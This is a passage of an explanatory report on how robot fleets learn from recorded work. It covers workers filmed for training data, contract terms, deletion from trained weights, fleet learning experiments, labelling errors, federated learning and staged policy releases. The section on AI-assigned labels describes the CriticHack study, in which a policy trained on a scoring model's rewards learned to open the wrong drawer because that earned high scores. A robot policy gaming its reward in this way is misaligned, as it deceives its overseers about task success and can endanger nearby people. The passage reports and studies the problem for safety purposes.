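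The July 2026 regulation changed none of this. It amends the AI Act and the rules on aviation safety and machinery, and it expressly leaves the GDPR unaffected. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate package that would change both the GDPR and the Data Act. It would amend the GDPR to recognise AI development as a possible legitimate interest, and the Data Act to let makers refuse to disclose trade secrets that are likely to leak to countries with weaker protection. The existing rules stand unless that package becomes law.

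### The United States

In the EU, a company needs a justification before it records anyone, whereas in most of the United States it may record unless a specific rule forbids it. No general federal privacy law protects private-sector employees. Federal wiretap law restricts secretly recording conversations, but it generally allows recording if one participant consents, and it does not cover silent video. Labour law prohibits employers from spying on union activity, and the National Labor Relations Board has required employers to bargain with unions over hidden cameras. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises. In a non-union plant in a state without stricter rules, an employer could probably put the silent 20-second clip to all four uses.

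State law can change that considerably. Illinois requires written notice and a signed release before a company collects biometric identifiers such as a scan of face geometry, and workers can sue over violations. Ordinary video doesn't trigger the law, but a robot that recognises workers by their faces probably would. California's privacy law has covered employees of larger businesses since 2023 and gives them rights to notice, access and deletion. From January 2027, Californian rules on automated decisions will also cover systems that largely replace human judgement in allocating work, setting pay or dismissing people.

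California and New York also have laws that require large warehouses to disclose productivity quotas in writing and to give workers data on their own speed on request. If a robot's log feeds into a quota, a packer could use these laws to find out how the employer measured the 40-second waits. The laws do not give the packer a say in whether the maker trains a policy on the video.

### Workers filmed to train robots

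The clearest evidence of what happens without strong rules comes from India, where companies are filming people to train robots. Most of this filming involves no robot on the factory floor. Workers wear head-mounted cameras that record "egocentric" video, which shows their hands from their own point of view. DW's *India's workers train AI that may replace them* (2026) reports that thousands of factory workers have taken part and that AI companies buy the footage.

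Scroll's *How Big Tech is harnessing the data of Indian factory workers* traced one widely shared video to a garment factory near Delhi owned by Pearl Global. The cameras came from Egolab, a start-up that the American company Build AI bought in March 2026. Egolab offered factories an efficiency report in return for access to their workers. Its sample report ranked the "best worker" and "worst worker", put the average worker's idle time at 2.2 hours a day, and mentioned people gathering near the wearer of one camera. The same recording thus served both robot training and performance monitoring, the two uses hardest to justify under the GDPR.

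Egolab's documents describe the workers as volunteers who can withdraw at any time. Workers told Scroll that nobody had asked for their consent. Egolab's head of business operations, Arnav Kabra, said the company had obtained it "in our own way" but did not elaborate. The Wire's *Told to train AI models, Indian workers fought back*, originally an openDemocracy investigation, supports the workers' account. It draws on interviews with 20 people at Pearl Global and an unrelated company, Pearl Apparel. Managers gave workers several explanations, including that the video would impress clients or train new staff. A human resources manager at Pearl Apparel said senior management hadn't told them the purpose either.

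Some workers removed the cameras' memory cards and found three-minute clips with their voices on them. Egolab says it blurs faces and mutes voices in the data it passes on. The clips don't disprove that, but they show that the recordings were unaltered when they were collected. Workers kept taking the cameras off, and the two factories dropped the project after about two weeks.

Egolab also said that it complied with India's data protection law, but that was easy to say because most of the law's consent rules don't take effect until mid-2027. Astha Kapoor of the Aapti Institute, a research firm in Bengaluru, argues that the law doesn't cover such footage anyway, since it hardly matters whose hands a robot learns from, and that workers need collective rights over it. Her case for collective rights is strong because possible job losses affect everyone in the trade, including people who refused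 the camera. Her legal argument is weaker for the original recordings because, according to Scroll, the camera team wrote down each device's serial number next to the worker's ID, which made the footage easy to trace to a person.

The practice continued after the publicity in April. In October, NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) described a packer in the southern city of Karur who earned $90 a month and was wearing a camera for the third time. The reporter told her what it was for. Others know the purpose when they sign up and are paid by the hour. Ravi Shankar, who heads Objectways, a Karur company that sells such data, said his Indian clients want robots for jobs they can't fill, such as tapping rubber trees. He doesn't expect robots to be cheaper than people there. The money often doesn't go to the people filmed. GoodElectronics' *Indian factory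 workers raise concerns over AI data collection and automation*, summarising a Guardian investigation, reports that factories were paid while many workers were not fully informed. India's IT ministry has opened an investigation into another data collector, Human Archive, according to the OECD's *India Probes AI Data Collection Practices Amid Privacy Concerns* (2026).

Tesla has brought the practice to Germany, where the rules are much stronger. it-daily's *Tesla Trains Optimus to Work Like a Human at German Factory* describes a plan to give selected workers at the Grünheide plant near Berlin backpack-mounted cameras, which would record tasks such as picking up tools to train the company's Optimus humanoid. Handelsblatt, the German newspaper that broke the story, reported that Tesla had not yet discussed the plan with the works council. Tesla didn't comment to the newspaper. MOZ's *Tesla in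 Grünheide* (2026) reports that by 20 August the plant had confirmed that it was collecting data and had started that month.

A camera worn by a known employee can monitor that employee, so Tesla needed the council's agreement before starting. However, mind's *Germany* reports that IG Metall is asking the labour courts to annul the council's election. In the United States, Tesla hires "data collection operators" to demonstrate movements. They at least know what the job is when they apply, unlike a sewing worker who is handed a camera in the middle of a shift.

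### What contracts decide

Factories are also giving away their own knowledge. Y Combinator's *Vision Lab* describes a start-up that pairs first-person factory video with knowledge of the plant's standard procedures and supplies both to AI laboratories. A competitor could learn far more from the two together than from the video alone.

A robot supply contract can have the same effect less visibly. *4 Risks Supply Chain Leaders Can't Ignore with Humanoid Robots*, from the American law firm Foley, warns that many standard agreements give vendors broad rights over anything related to their systems. A vendor could then train on data from one customer's operations and sell the improvement to that customer's competitors. A customer that changes vendors may also be unable to take the datasets and task settings it helped create.

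Neither European nor American law gives anyone general ownership of raw sensor readings, so it is more useful to start by settling who may do what with them than by asking who owns them. The terms below are illustrative.

| Issue | Broad term favouring the maker | Narrower term favouring the factory |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Maker controls everything the robot records | Factory controls recordings from its site and licenses them for listed purposes |
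| Training | Use for "improving products and services" | Separate permission for training, with video and machine data listed apart |
| Pooling | Use for any customer's robots | Use for this factory's policy only, or pooling after removal of confidential parts and processes |
| Deletion | When the maker no longer needs the data | Fixed dates for recordings and copies, and exclusion from later training |
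| Changing supplier | Maker keeps labels and task settings | Factory receives them in a usable format |

Pooling data across sites is the hardest of these issues to settle. A fleet that learns from every site will encounter rare failures sooner, including some dangerous ones. A factory that refuses to share still benefits from everyone else's recordings, so a maker can fairly charge it more. The risk of sharing depends on the data. A video of a robot dropping a standard plastic tote reveals little, while the sequence for assembling an unreleased battery could be worth more to a competitor than the robot itself. BMW and Schaeffler, which both work with Hexagon, may be willing to share data on how a robot keeps its balance but not on what it is assembling.

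The factory cannot sign away its workers' rights in any of these clauses. Even if the contract gives the robot maker unlimited rights to train on the data, the GDPR still applies to images of workers' faces.

### Why deletion doesn't reach the policy

A policy doesn't keep its training videos in a folder. It consists of millions or billions of numbers, called weights, and training changes them in small steps:

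new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Each training step reduces the policy's error on the current batch of examples by moving its weights opposite to the gradient, the direction in which that error grows fastest. If the batch includes the worker's clip, the clip slightly alters a large share of the weights, and every later step builds on those altered weights. Deleting the file doesn't change the weights. Subtracting the clip's original contribution wouldn't remove its influence either, because all the later steps would have been different without the clip.

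The only sure way to remove a clip's influence from a trained policy is to go back to a version saved before the clip was used and retrain from there without it. This can take as much computation as the original training. A maker can reduce the retraining by dividing its data into ten parts and training a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model, but each model then learns from much less data. Faster methods adjust the finished weights to approximate a policy trained without the clip. It is difficult to prove that these methods have worked, especially for a clip whose influence was barely measurable to begin with.

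One clip usually has very little influence on a trained policy. Build AI has published 100,000 hours of egocentric video, of which a 20-second clip is one part in 18 million. Retraining a fleet's policy to remove one clip would be hard to justify on practical grounds. The case for retraining is much stronger when an entire factory withdraws, or when the maker never had the right to use the recordings.

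The law hasn't settled how far deletion must go. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded in December 2024 that whether a trained model still contains personal data depends on the case. Recovering a face would probably be difficult from a policy that outputs only arm movements, and easier from a model that also generates video. The board added that regulators can order a company to erase a model built on unlawfully processed data. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete the facial recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent.

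Copies of published data are a further problem. Voxel51's *Dataset Card for Egocentric 10K* offers 416 samples, all from one factory, from a public collection of factory workers' head-camera video. Anyone can load them with a few lines of code, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded or find every policy trained on them.

A realistic contract therefore requires the maker to record which data went into each version of a policy. When a worker or factory validly objects to a recording, the maker stops using it, deletes its copies, tells everyone who received one, and leaves the recording out the next time it trains a policy from scratch. Until then, robots at other companies' plants may keep using what they learned from the recording.

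## How a fleet learns from its own work

To learn from recordings of a robot at work, a training program also needs information about which movements were worth copying, called the training signal. This can come from people who demonstrate the task, from people who correct the robot while it works, or from the robot's own runs once somebody has marked which ones succeeded. Makers generally use these sources in that order, because a robot that almost never succeeds has too few successes to learn from. Each source takes less human effort per hour of robot experience than the one before, but also puts less human judgement into each example.

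### Demonstrations and corrections

Imitation learning trains a policy to reproduce what an expert did. In the simplest form, an operator teleoperates the robot through a task many times, and the training program adjusts the policy until it roughly reproduces the operator's movements when given the same camera images. This method has a weakness, which is that errors compound. A skilled operator rarely leaves the gripper two centimetres to the left of a bracket, so the demonstrations don't show how to recover from there. When the policy drifts slightly, it receives images unlike any in its training data and drifts further.

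The remedy is to let the policy run and collect the expert's actions in the situations it reaches. An earlier method called DAgger did this by switching control between the expert and the policy at random. To the person at the controls, this can feel like a lag in the steering, and people steer worse when they feel a lag. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the person decide when to switch, which is why it is called "human-gated". The policy runs until the person sees it heading for an unsafe situation, takes over, brings the machine back to a safe one and returns control. Only what the person does while in control enters the training data.

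Kelly and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car and a real one, each weaving between simulated stationary vehicles. In simulation, the car learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger or plain imitation. They warned that the method does not suit work where the expert can't quickly recognise an unsafe situation and react to it. This is a serious restriction for a supervisor watching twenty robots through camera feeds, so allocating remote helpers is a matter of safety as well as staffing.

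Robots improve far more from an hour of corrections than from an hour of further demonstrations. *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied HG-DAgger to two-armed robots from the Chinese maker AgiBot that restocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes. The robots sent recordings of their runs to one training server, which returned new weights within seconds or tens of seconds. Each robot installed the weights between runs, so no recording mixed two policies. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised the success rate from 57.6 to 61.2 percent, while a three-hour session of robot work with human corrections raised it from 57.1 to 80 percent.

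However, people correct robots inconsistently. One operator might lift a teapot by the handle while another steadies the spout. In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used HG-DAgger on four tasks lasting several minutes each. The average score rose only from about 0.68 to 0.73, and the score for tea-making fell. They suspect that variation in the human corrections was the cause.

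### How 96 robots learned from their successes

HG-DAgger still needs a person at the controls for every lesson. Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove that requirement in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. The team, from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and the computing company Infinigence AI, trained policies on up to 96 AgiBot G2 robots at a single site. The policy ran on cloud servers, which sent each robot its movements in chunks of about one second. Controlling balance this way would be dangerous, but these robots had wheeled bases and performed tabletop tasks.

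For each task, the team first trained a policy on demonstrations and then improved it with HG-DAgger across several robots. It discarded the start of every human takeover, when operators tend to hesitate or jerk the controls. From then on, nobody supplied any more movements. The aim was to maximise

J(θ) = the probability that a run succeeds under a policy with weights θ.

Labeling a three-minute run "failed" doesn't show exactly when it went wrong or what the robot should have done. The method addresses this problem in six steps.

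1. **Pool the runs.** Each robot works at its own pace and stores its current run locally. It uploads the run only once it is complete and has a label.
2. **Label them.** An operator marks each run as a success or a failure. Successful runs go into a shared buffer, and their movements become the examples to copy. The policy never copies movements from a failed run.
3. **Turn each failure into a query.** The program cuts out up to three seconds of the failed run, ending a third of a second before the recording stops, because the last frames may show only what the robot did after things had gone wrong. It describes each frame by its image features and the robot's joint positions.
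4. **Search the successes.** The program looks for moments in successful runs, often from other robots, that resemble the clip.
5. **Train more on what it finds.** The ten best-matching segments, each extended by a second at both ends, get a higher priority in training.
6. **Return the policy.** After every 500 training steps, the servers that control the robots receive the new weights, and the next runs supply fresh successes and failures.

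For step 4, the program compares the failed clip with a successful run frame by frame:

cost = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_M) ÷ M

Here M is the number of frames in the clip, and each d is the distance between one of its frames and the matching frame in the successful run. Matches must advance through the successful run one or two frames at a time, which preserves the order of events but allows for robots that work at different speeds. The program finds the closest match in every successful run and keeps the ten closest overall.

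Suppose a robot catches a phone charger on the edge of its compartment. The search might find ten runs in which a robot held the charger at a similar angle and got it in. The priority of each one-second chunk of successful movement then changes as follows:

new priority = 0.88 × old priority + share of the chunk inside a retrieved segment

A new chunk starts at 0.5. If the search retrieves all of it, its priority becomes 1.44, while a chunk that the search passes over drops to 0.44. Training draws chunks in proportion to priority, so the charger movements now come up more than three times as often. The training objective is to minimise

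loss(θ) = − Σ (wᵢ ÷ Σw) × log π_θ(Aᵢ | oᵢ, g)

where wᵢ is a chunk's priority, Aᵢ the recorded movement, oᵢ what the robot sensed and g the instruction. A lower loss means that the policy is more likely to repeat the successful movement in the same situation. (Exact probabilities are expensive to compute for this type of policy, so the team used a closely related loss.)

Yu and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for concentrating on failures. If a task consists of independent stages, the benefit of practising one stage grows with the square of its failure rate. A stage that fails 20 percent of the time should therefore get four times as much practice as one that fails 10 percent.

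### What the trials found

The team tested each policy in 120 trials, split between two robots that had supplied no training data. The figures are success rates in percent.

| Task | After demonstrations | After corrections | After fleet experience | Robots in the last stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower arrangement | 35.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 16 |
| Clothes folding | 65.0 | 85.8 | 98.3 | 16 |
| Phone charging | 15.8 | 60.0 | 97.5 | 16 |
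| Stool assembly | 63.3 | 81.7 | 93.3 | 32 |
| Phone packaging | 1.7 | 79.2 | 98.3 | 96 |
| Mean | 36.3 | 81.0 | 97.3 | |

Phone packaging has ten steps, and a failure at any step fails the whole run. If the steps were equally hard and independent, the earlier overall success rate of 79.2 percent would mean about 97.7 percent per step, and the later rate of 98.3 percent would mean about 99.8. The 96 robots together completed about 24 runs a minute, so supervisors would face about 300 failures an hour at the earlier rate and about 24 at the later one. With only 120 trials, though, the true value of the later rate could plausibly be anywhere from 94 to 99.5 percent.

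Yu and colleagues compared their method with two others that kept using human corrections. RLT, which learns adjustments to a fixed policy on a single robot, averaged 85.0 percent. RECAP, which estimates how much each action improved the chances of success and trains on collected fleet data, averaged 85.8 percent. The comparison favors the new method because it had far more data. On phone packaging, its 96 robots collected 9,834 runs, while RLT had about 40 and RECAP about 1,400. With 16 robots, the new method succeeded in 104 of the 120 packaging trials and RLT in 102. The study gives stronger evidence that the method can use large amounts of easily collected experience than that it learns more from each run.

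The policies also beat six human teleoperators, who averaged 80.7 percent. Individual operators ranged from 25 to 95 percent on phone packaging. Because the operators worked through a robot's arms, the comparison doesn't show how the policies would do against someone packing phones by hand.

On phone packaging with 16 robots, the full method reached a success rate of 86.7 percent. Without the extra second at each end of the retrieved segments, the rate fell to 57.5 percent. Without retrieval, when the policy trained on all successful runs equally, it fell to 64.2 percent, below the 79.2 percent the policy had started from. The mathematical argument predicts that copying successes equally should still help a little, but it covers only one very small training step on runs from the current policy. The experiment involved thousands of steps on a mixture of older runs. A company that just feeds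 its robots' successes back into training may therefore make the robots worse.

Fleets of four or eight robots also made the policy worse. Success at phone packaging was 50.8 percent with four robots, 70.8 with eight, 86.7 with 16, 92.5 with 32, 95.0 with 64 and 98.3 with 96. Yu and colleagues suggest that small fleets don't collect enough varied successes to match their failures. However, they held the time per robot fixed, so larger fleets also had more data. The results don't show whether 16 robots working for six days would do as well as 96 working for one.

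Discarding the movements in failed runs also wastes information. Wang and colleagues kept them and used reinforcement learning, with a second network predicting how likely an action is to lead to success. Sixteen AgiBot robots trained one shared policy on eight tasks to an average score of 0.95, against 0.85 with HG-DAgger. These scores include partial credit for completed steps on the longer tasks. AgiBot has a commercial interest in the results and took part in all three fleet studies, so a replication by another maker would be valuable.

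### Faults and the work people still did

An incident occurred every 22 minutes on average during the 96-robot run. The team counted 30 incidents on 22 robots, most of them computing or network faults. In one small correlated failure, a lack of computer memory stopped four neighbouring robots within two minutes, and they did not return that day. Yet the fleet lost only 1.3 percent of robot time to faults, because the training system restarted each failed robot's software separately while the others kept working. Yu and colleagues replayed the day's records and estimated that the fleet would have collected only a third as many runs if every update had waited for every robot.

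If a robot's software crashes and restarts, a movement computed from a camera image taken before the crash can still arrive. The robot might then carry out a movement meant for a different situation, and the recording would pair that movement with the wrong image without raising an alarm. To prevent this, every message identifies the robot and its current software process, and a restarted robot rejects messages addressed to the earlier process.

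The need for human work limited the fleet more than faults did. Outside the lunch break, an average of only 65 of the 96 robots were moving, and resets interrupted them far more often than breakdowns did. Operators laid out the phones, chargers and boxes again after each run, judged whether it had succeeded, watched for danger and repaired hardware. At 24 runs a minute, they had to judge a run every two and a half seconds. The method learns from the fleet's experience, but it removes only one kind of human work, which is having an expert control the robots. A real packing line would need less resetting, since the next box arrives anyway.

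Data traffic was also far heavier than in an ordinary plant. One phone-packaging run takes up about 1.58 GB, so the day's 9,834 runs came to roughly 15 TB, sent over a dedicated 30 Gbit/s connection. A factory that filters its video on site would have to decide which recordings of successful runs to keep before knowing which failures they might help fix.

None of the trials measured safety near people. The scoring rules penalise a robot for knocking over a vase, dropping a screw or poking the table, but not for passing close to somebody's hand. If it does so and the phone still ends up in its box, the run counts as a success and the policy learns to repeat it. In most of the tasks, a robot also fails if it makes no progress for eight seconds. That is reasonable at an empty table, but if operators labelled runs by the same rule beside a busy assembly line, a robot that waited ten seconds for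 a worker to move would count as a failure, and the wait would be left out of the training data. The study was also limited to one robot model, a separate policy for each task and training runs of seven or eight hours.

### How wrong labels spread

Once robots learn from their own runs, the person who labels a run decides what the whole fleet will copy. Marking a good run as a failure does little harm, because it only prompts a pointless search, but marking a bad run as a success adds bad movements to the examples. Retrieval may make this worse, because the final seconds of a mislabelled failure look very much like other failures, so the search is likely to select them and give them extra weight. Yu and colleagues did not test this, but it follows from how the search works.

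Robot runs are easy to mislabel. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) points out that many systems let the robot's own success detector label its runs, and that a policy trained to copy those runs cannot detect which ones ended badly. Human labels have problems too. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026), a collection of 3,718 labelled robot runs, relies on a single operator's judgement for each label. Its failed runs also continued until the operator stopped them, while successful runs ended when the task was complete. A model trained to recognise success from these recordings could learn to use their length instead of the robot's work.

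Random labeling mistakes seem to be tolerable. In *PAVE* (2026), success on a simulated benchmark fell from 87.0 to 83.8 percent when 10 percent of the labels on the robot's own runs were flipped, and to 82.7 percent when 20 percent were flipped. But labeling mistakes in a factory are seldom random. If one shift lead accepts parts with small scratches, every scratched part gets the same wrong label, and the errors don't cancel out. *PAVE* treats systematic errors as a separate risk that needs a targeted audit.

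Auditors should try to correct labels before deleting recordings, because small datasets need the examples. *Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (2026) examined recordings whose written instruction didn't match what the robot did. On a real robot, removing the suspect recordings raised average success from 73.8 to 78.8 percent, while correcting their instructions raised it to 90.0 percent.

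When verdicts are due every few seconds, the obvious way to save effort is to have another AI model do the labelling. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong while the usual checks look fine. The researchers trained a robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from a model that watches video of each attempt. On the real arm, success rose from 10.8 to 17.5 percent, but trials in which the arm opened the wrong drawer and failed at the task rose from 8.3 to 24.2 percent. When the training used the true outcome instead of the model's scores, success reached 20.0 percent and wrong-drawer failures were 10.0 percent.

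The reason lies in what the scores are compared with. This kind of training changes how often each outcome occurs roughly as follows:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score ÷ β)

where β limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. An outcome becomes more common if it scores better than the outcomes it can replace. Most failures hardly moved anything and scored very low. Opening the wrong drawer looked like work, so it scored well and grew along with success. The scoring model still seemed accurate, because it ranked a random success above a random failure 85 percent of the time. When the failure was a wrong drawer, that dropped to 54 percent, little better than a coin toss. In a car plant, the equivalent would be a robot that gets better at filling the sequencing trolley and also puts in more brackets for the wrong car. Luo and colleagues largely fixed the problem by rescoring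 each attempt on images in which every object the instruction didn't mention was back in its original place.

### Local habits and provenance

A shared policy also learns quirks that nobody would call errors. When Yu and colleagues used HG-DAgger with a single robot, success at stool assembly on the test robots fell from 63.3 to 1.7 percent. They suggest that the policy had adapted to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. Using more robots dilutes such quirks, but the robots don't contribute equally. In the 96-robot experiment, some robots completed 45 runs and others 222, and some succeeded most of the time while others mostly failed. Because the policy learns movements only from successful runs, the fleet learns mainly from the stations where the work already goes well.

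Across companies, the habits robots learn may matter more. Suppose one warehouse keeps people out of the robots' area and rewards fast, wide arm movements. Its robots produce many successes per hour, and the resulting policy is sent to a second warehouse, where packers stand next to the robots. The policy could endanger those packers even though nobody at either site made a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues list the spread of unsafe knowledge through a fleet as a risk of networking robots, distinct from the risks each robot can handle alone. In the fleet studies, working robots received new policies automatically during training, which is acceptable in a supervised laboratory but does not allow for the release testing a factory needs.

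Tracing a bad habit to its source requires provenance, a record of where each training example came from and what happened to it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says training data should preserve the source of each action, the evidence for its outcome and every change to the record. It also recommends marking the periods before, during and after a human intervention, so that a person's rescue isn't counted as the policy's success. For a commercial fleet, the record should also include the site, the policy version, who or what assigned the label, and the maker's permission to use the recording. Without these, a maker can't honour a factory's objection or find the other runs that a careless labeller approved.

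In the 96-robot system, each training process kept its latest 350,000 frames of successful work, or about 100 phone-packaging runs. A run could leave this buffer within hours, but its effect on the weights remained. A supervisor who corrects a run's label the next morning may therefore be too late to stop the policy from copying that run, and can then only use the archive to work out which policy versions it affected.

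Records show what a policy was trained on but not which examples caused a particular behaviour. *CUPID* (2025) addresses this with influence functions, which estimate how a policy's performance would change if a given demonstration counted for more or less in training. Influence is harder to estimate for robots than for image classifiers, because a robot policy is trained to match recorded actions but its success depends on a long series of actions in the physical world. An investigator can use these estimates to decide which recordings to look at first.

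### Central pooling and federated learning

All three fleet studies gathered the recordings in one place. Federated learning leaves them at the sites. Each site trains its own copy of the policy and sends only the changed weights to a server, which averages them:

shared weights = Σ (nₖ ÷ n) × weights from site k

where nₖ is the number of examples at site k and n is the total. The server sends the average back, and the cycle repeats. This appeals to factories that don't want video of their workers or products to leave the building. Privacy also motivated an earlier robot method, *FedVLA* (2025), though with homes in mind.

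In simulation, federated training can work as well as pooling the data. Duan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning*, divided 40 simulated tasks among eight sites. With π0.5, a strong pretrained policy, federated training reached 97.5 percent success and central training 97.0. With a small policy that had much less pretraining, federated training reached only 75.3 percent, against 90.0 for central training. The small policy had to change a lot to learn its tasks, so the copies trained at different sites diverged and their average suited none of the sites.

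When real robot arms stacked coloured cubes, central training clearly outperformed federated training, even with the strong policy. With two sites, central training succeeded in 70.8 percent of trials and federated training in 55.0 percent. In a separate experiment with three sites, the figures were 67.8 and 43.3 percent. The federated policy usually reached the right cube but couldn't grip it firmly or stack it precisely. Duan and colleagues blame differences in calibration and in operators' habits. All the arms were the same model, but the recorded wrist positions at two of the sites were about 100 degrees apart and did not overlap. A command that turned the wrist correctly at one site would have been badly wrong at the other. A shared calibration procedure might close part of the gap, and it would be much easier to impose on one maker's industrial robots than on these hobby arms.

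The experiments used cheap arms, an easy task and 300 demonstrations each, so the size of the gap may not carry over to a humanoid fleet, but its direction probably will, since factories differ in lighting, fixtures and working habits as well as calibration. Bandwidth is a smaller obstacle. A full update of π0.5 takes 7.24 GB per round, but training only a small set of added weights cuts this to 0.24 GB, and in simulation a policy trained this way did just as well after more rounds. Sites can also keep part of the policy private and share the rest. That helped the weakest policy, but the shared part failed every task by itself, so a new customer couldn't download it and start work.

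Federated learning solves fewer data governance problems than its reputation suggests. The weights that leave a site still derive from its workers' movements and its production methods, and they can reveal something about both. Federated learning also makes wrong labels harder to find. If a task labelled a success looks suspicious, a maker with pooled recordings can open the video and see that the part was scratched. With only weights, the maker can reject a site's entire update, but it has to ask the site to check its own labels.

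## How a new policy is tested and released to every robot

A flaw in a shared policy can affect many robots at once, whereas a worn joint makes only one robot drop parts. If the policy fails on a new kind of shiny packaging, every robot that handles the packaging may drop it, probably on the same morning. Swapping in a spare robot with the same policy won't help.

If faults stop each of 100 robots 1 percent of the time, one robot is down on average. When the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more robots are down at any given moment is less than one in ten million. If instead a single shared fault stops the whole fleet 1 percent of the time, the average is still one robot, but supervisors sometimes face 100 stopped robots at once. The average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to how many people a site needs on a bad day.

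Rare faults also become frequent when many robots share a policy. A fault that occurs once in 50,000 tasks would affect a robot doing 200 tasks a day about once every 250 working days, but a fleet of 1,000 such robots would encounter it about four times a day.

### Releasing a policy in stages

*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after delivery, applies approval to updates rather than to individual actions. It also points out that robot safety standards assume fixed behaviour and offer no clear way to recertify a robot whose behaviour changes. The sequence below adapts ordinary software practice to machines that can injure people, though manufacturers' procedures vary.

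| Step | What happens | Who should decide whether to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen version | Training stops, and the weights get an identifier along with the software and settings they need | The maker's head of training |
| Regression tests | Robots repeat established tasks and situations that caused past failures | A test team that doesn't report to the head of training |
| Simulation | The policy runs through rare and dangerous situations | The test team, with a safety engineer choosing the dangerous cases |
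| Shadow running | The new policy receives live images while the old one moves the robot | The test team, once the employer has agreed to any extra recording |
| A few robots | The new policy controls a handful of closely watched robots | The maker's safety engineer and the site manager, jointly |
| Wider release | More robots install it in stages, with a pause after each | Each employer for its own site, after the integrator has checked for local differences |
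| Rollback | Robots return to the previous version | The maker for the fleet, the site manager for one site |

The people who trained a policy want to see it in use, so they shouldn't be able to release it alone. Stopping a release should be easier than starting one, so a single on-site supervisor should be able to halt the trial robots, but resuming should require approval from both the maker and the site. In medicine, guidance from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) covers whether and how a user can reject an algorithm change or roll it back. A robot contract should specify this too, especially when the maker still owns the robot.

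Engineers need to read regression results task by task, because the overall score can rise when a new policy folds cartons better but lifts totes worse. Simulation makes it easy to test what happens when someone steps in front of a loaded robot, but it reproduces friction and soft materials poorly. In shadow running, the new policy processes live camera images of real parts in real lighting while the old policy controls the robot. Because the new policy's actions are never carried out, engineers can't see where its small errors would lead.

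The trial on a few robots has to last long enough to reveal rare faults. Suppose the new policy has a fault that appears once in 5,000 tasks, and ten trial robots do 2,000 tasks a day between them. The chance of seeing the fault on the first day is about 33 percent. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes about 15,000 tasks, or seven and a half days. The trial should also include awkward stations and the night shift, or the conditions that trigger the fault may never occur.

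Rollback is quick only if each robot stores the previous version of the policy. The robot should switch when its hands are empty and its posture is stable, and it should check the maker's signature on the old version as strictly as on a new one. Rollback also restores the old policy's faults, and the old policy may fail if the site has since changed its trays to suit the new one, so engineers should test the rollback before the release.

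### What a good test result proves

The 98.3 percent success rate on phone packaging in *Learning from Fleet Experience* came from 118 successes in 120 trials. The range of true rates compatible with that result, about 94 to 99.5 percent, comes from a standard formula, the Wilson interval:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The interval accounts only for random variation in those trials, which took place on two robots. Accounting for differences between robots, shifts and factories would widen it.

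The observed failure rate is 1.67 percent. At 20,000 task cycles a day, which 100 robots doing 200 tasks each would reach, it means

20,000 × 0.0167 = about 333 task failures a day.

Across the interval, the number could range from about 90 to about 1,170, so an employer deciding how many supervisors to hire would need a longer test.

Most of these would be task failures that endanger no one, such as a charger left outside its box. A dangerous failure exposes someone to injury, and it can happen even when the robot completes its task. Dangerous failures are hopefully too rare for 120 trials to reveal.

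If dangerous events occur at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn). Setting this chance to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

λ = ln(20) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

To show with 95 percent confidence that dangerous events occur less than once in a million hours, a maker therefore needs about 3 million hours without one. If one occurs, it needs about 4.7 million. Even if Agility's reported 65,000 operating hours included no dangerous events, they would only establish a rate below one in about 21,700 hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 robots working 16 hours a day would have about five dangerous events a week.

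Such a fleet would need just over six months to collect 3 million hours, and those hours count fully only if the policy and the working conditions stay the same. If the policy changed every week, each version would collect 112,000 hours, enough to establish a rate below one in about 37,000 hours. Operating experience alone therefore can't show that a frequently updated policy meets the stricter limit that requires 3 million hours.

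### Successful tasks that break safety rules

*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often robots complete a task but behave unsafely. It kept the tasks and success criteria of two existing simulated benchmarks, one with a robot arm at a table and one with a mobile robot in a kitchen, and used recordings of each run to check up to eight safety rules. A robot broke a rule if, for example, it pressed on furniture with more than 200 newtons, moved a neighbouring object by more than 5 millimetres, or tilted a carried object by more than 15 degrees. Each rule applied only where it made sense for the task, so a robot could tilt a bottle to put it in a wine rack.

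The team tested 18 policies at the table, with 800 runs each. It tested nine in the kitchen, with 50 runs for each of 18 tasks. Fifteen of the tabletop policies succeeded more than 90 percent of the time, but they broke at least one rule in 18 to 28 percent of runs. In the kitchen, 38 to 56 percent of the successful runs broke a rule.

Choosing a release by success rate can therefore mean choosing the worse-behaved policy. GR00T-N1.7 succeeded 24.8 percentage points more often than the older OpenVLA-7B, but broke rules in 28.0 percent of runs against 22.6 percent. Fan and colleagues also scored how badly each rule was broken, since a push of 201 newtons and a blow of 500 both exceed the limit:

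severity = (force − 200) ÷ 200, limited to between 0 and 1

The push scores 0.005 and the blow scores 1. A maker can also use the rule checks in training. When the team trained one policy to prefer runs that followed the rules, the policy's share of safe runs on one group of tasks rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent.

These percentages are strong evidence that a success rate can't replace a safety test. A small trial on a real arm also found successful runs that broke rules. The percentages are not injury rates, because the simulated scenes contained no people and a violation could be as harmless as nudging a salt shaker by 6 millimetres. A maker could add the same kind of check to its regression tests, with limits suited to the site and people in the scene.

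### When a camera fails

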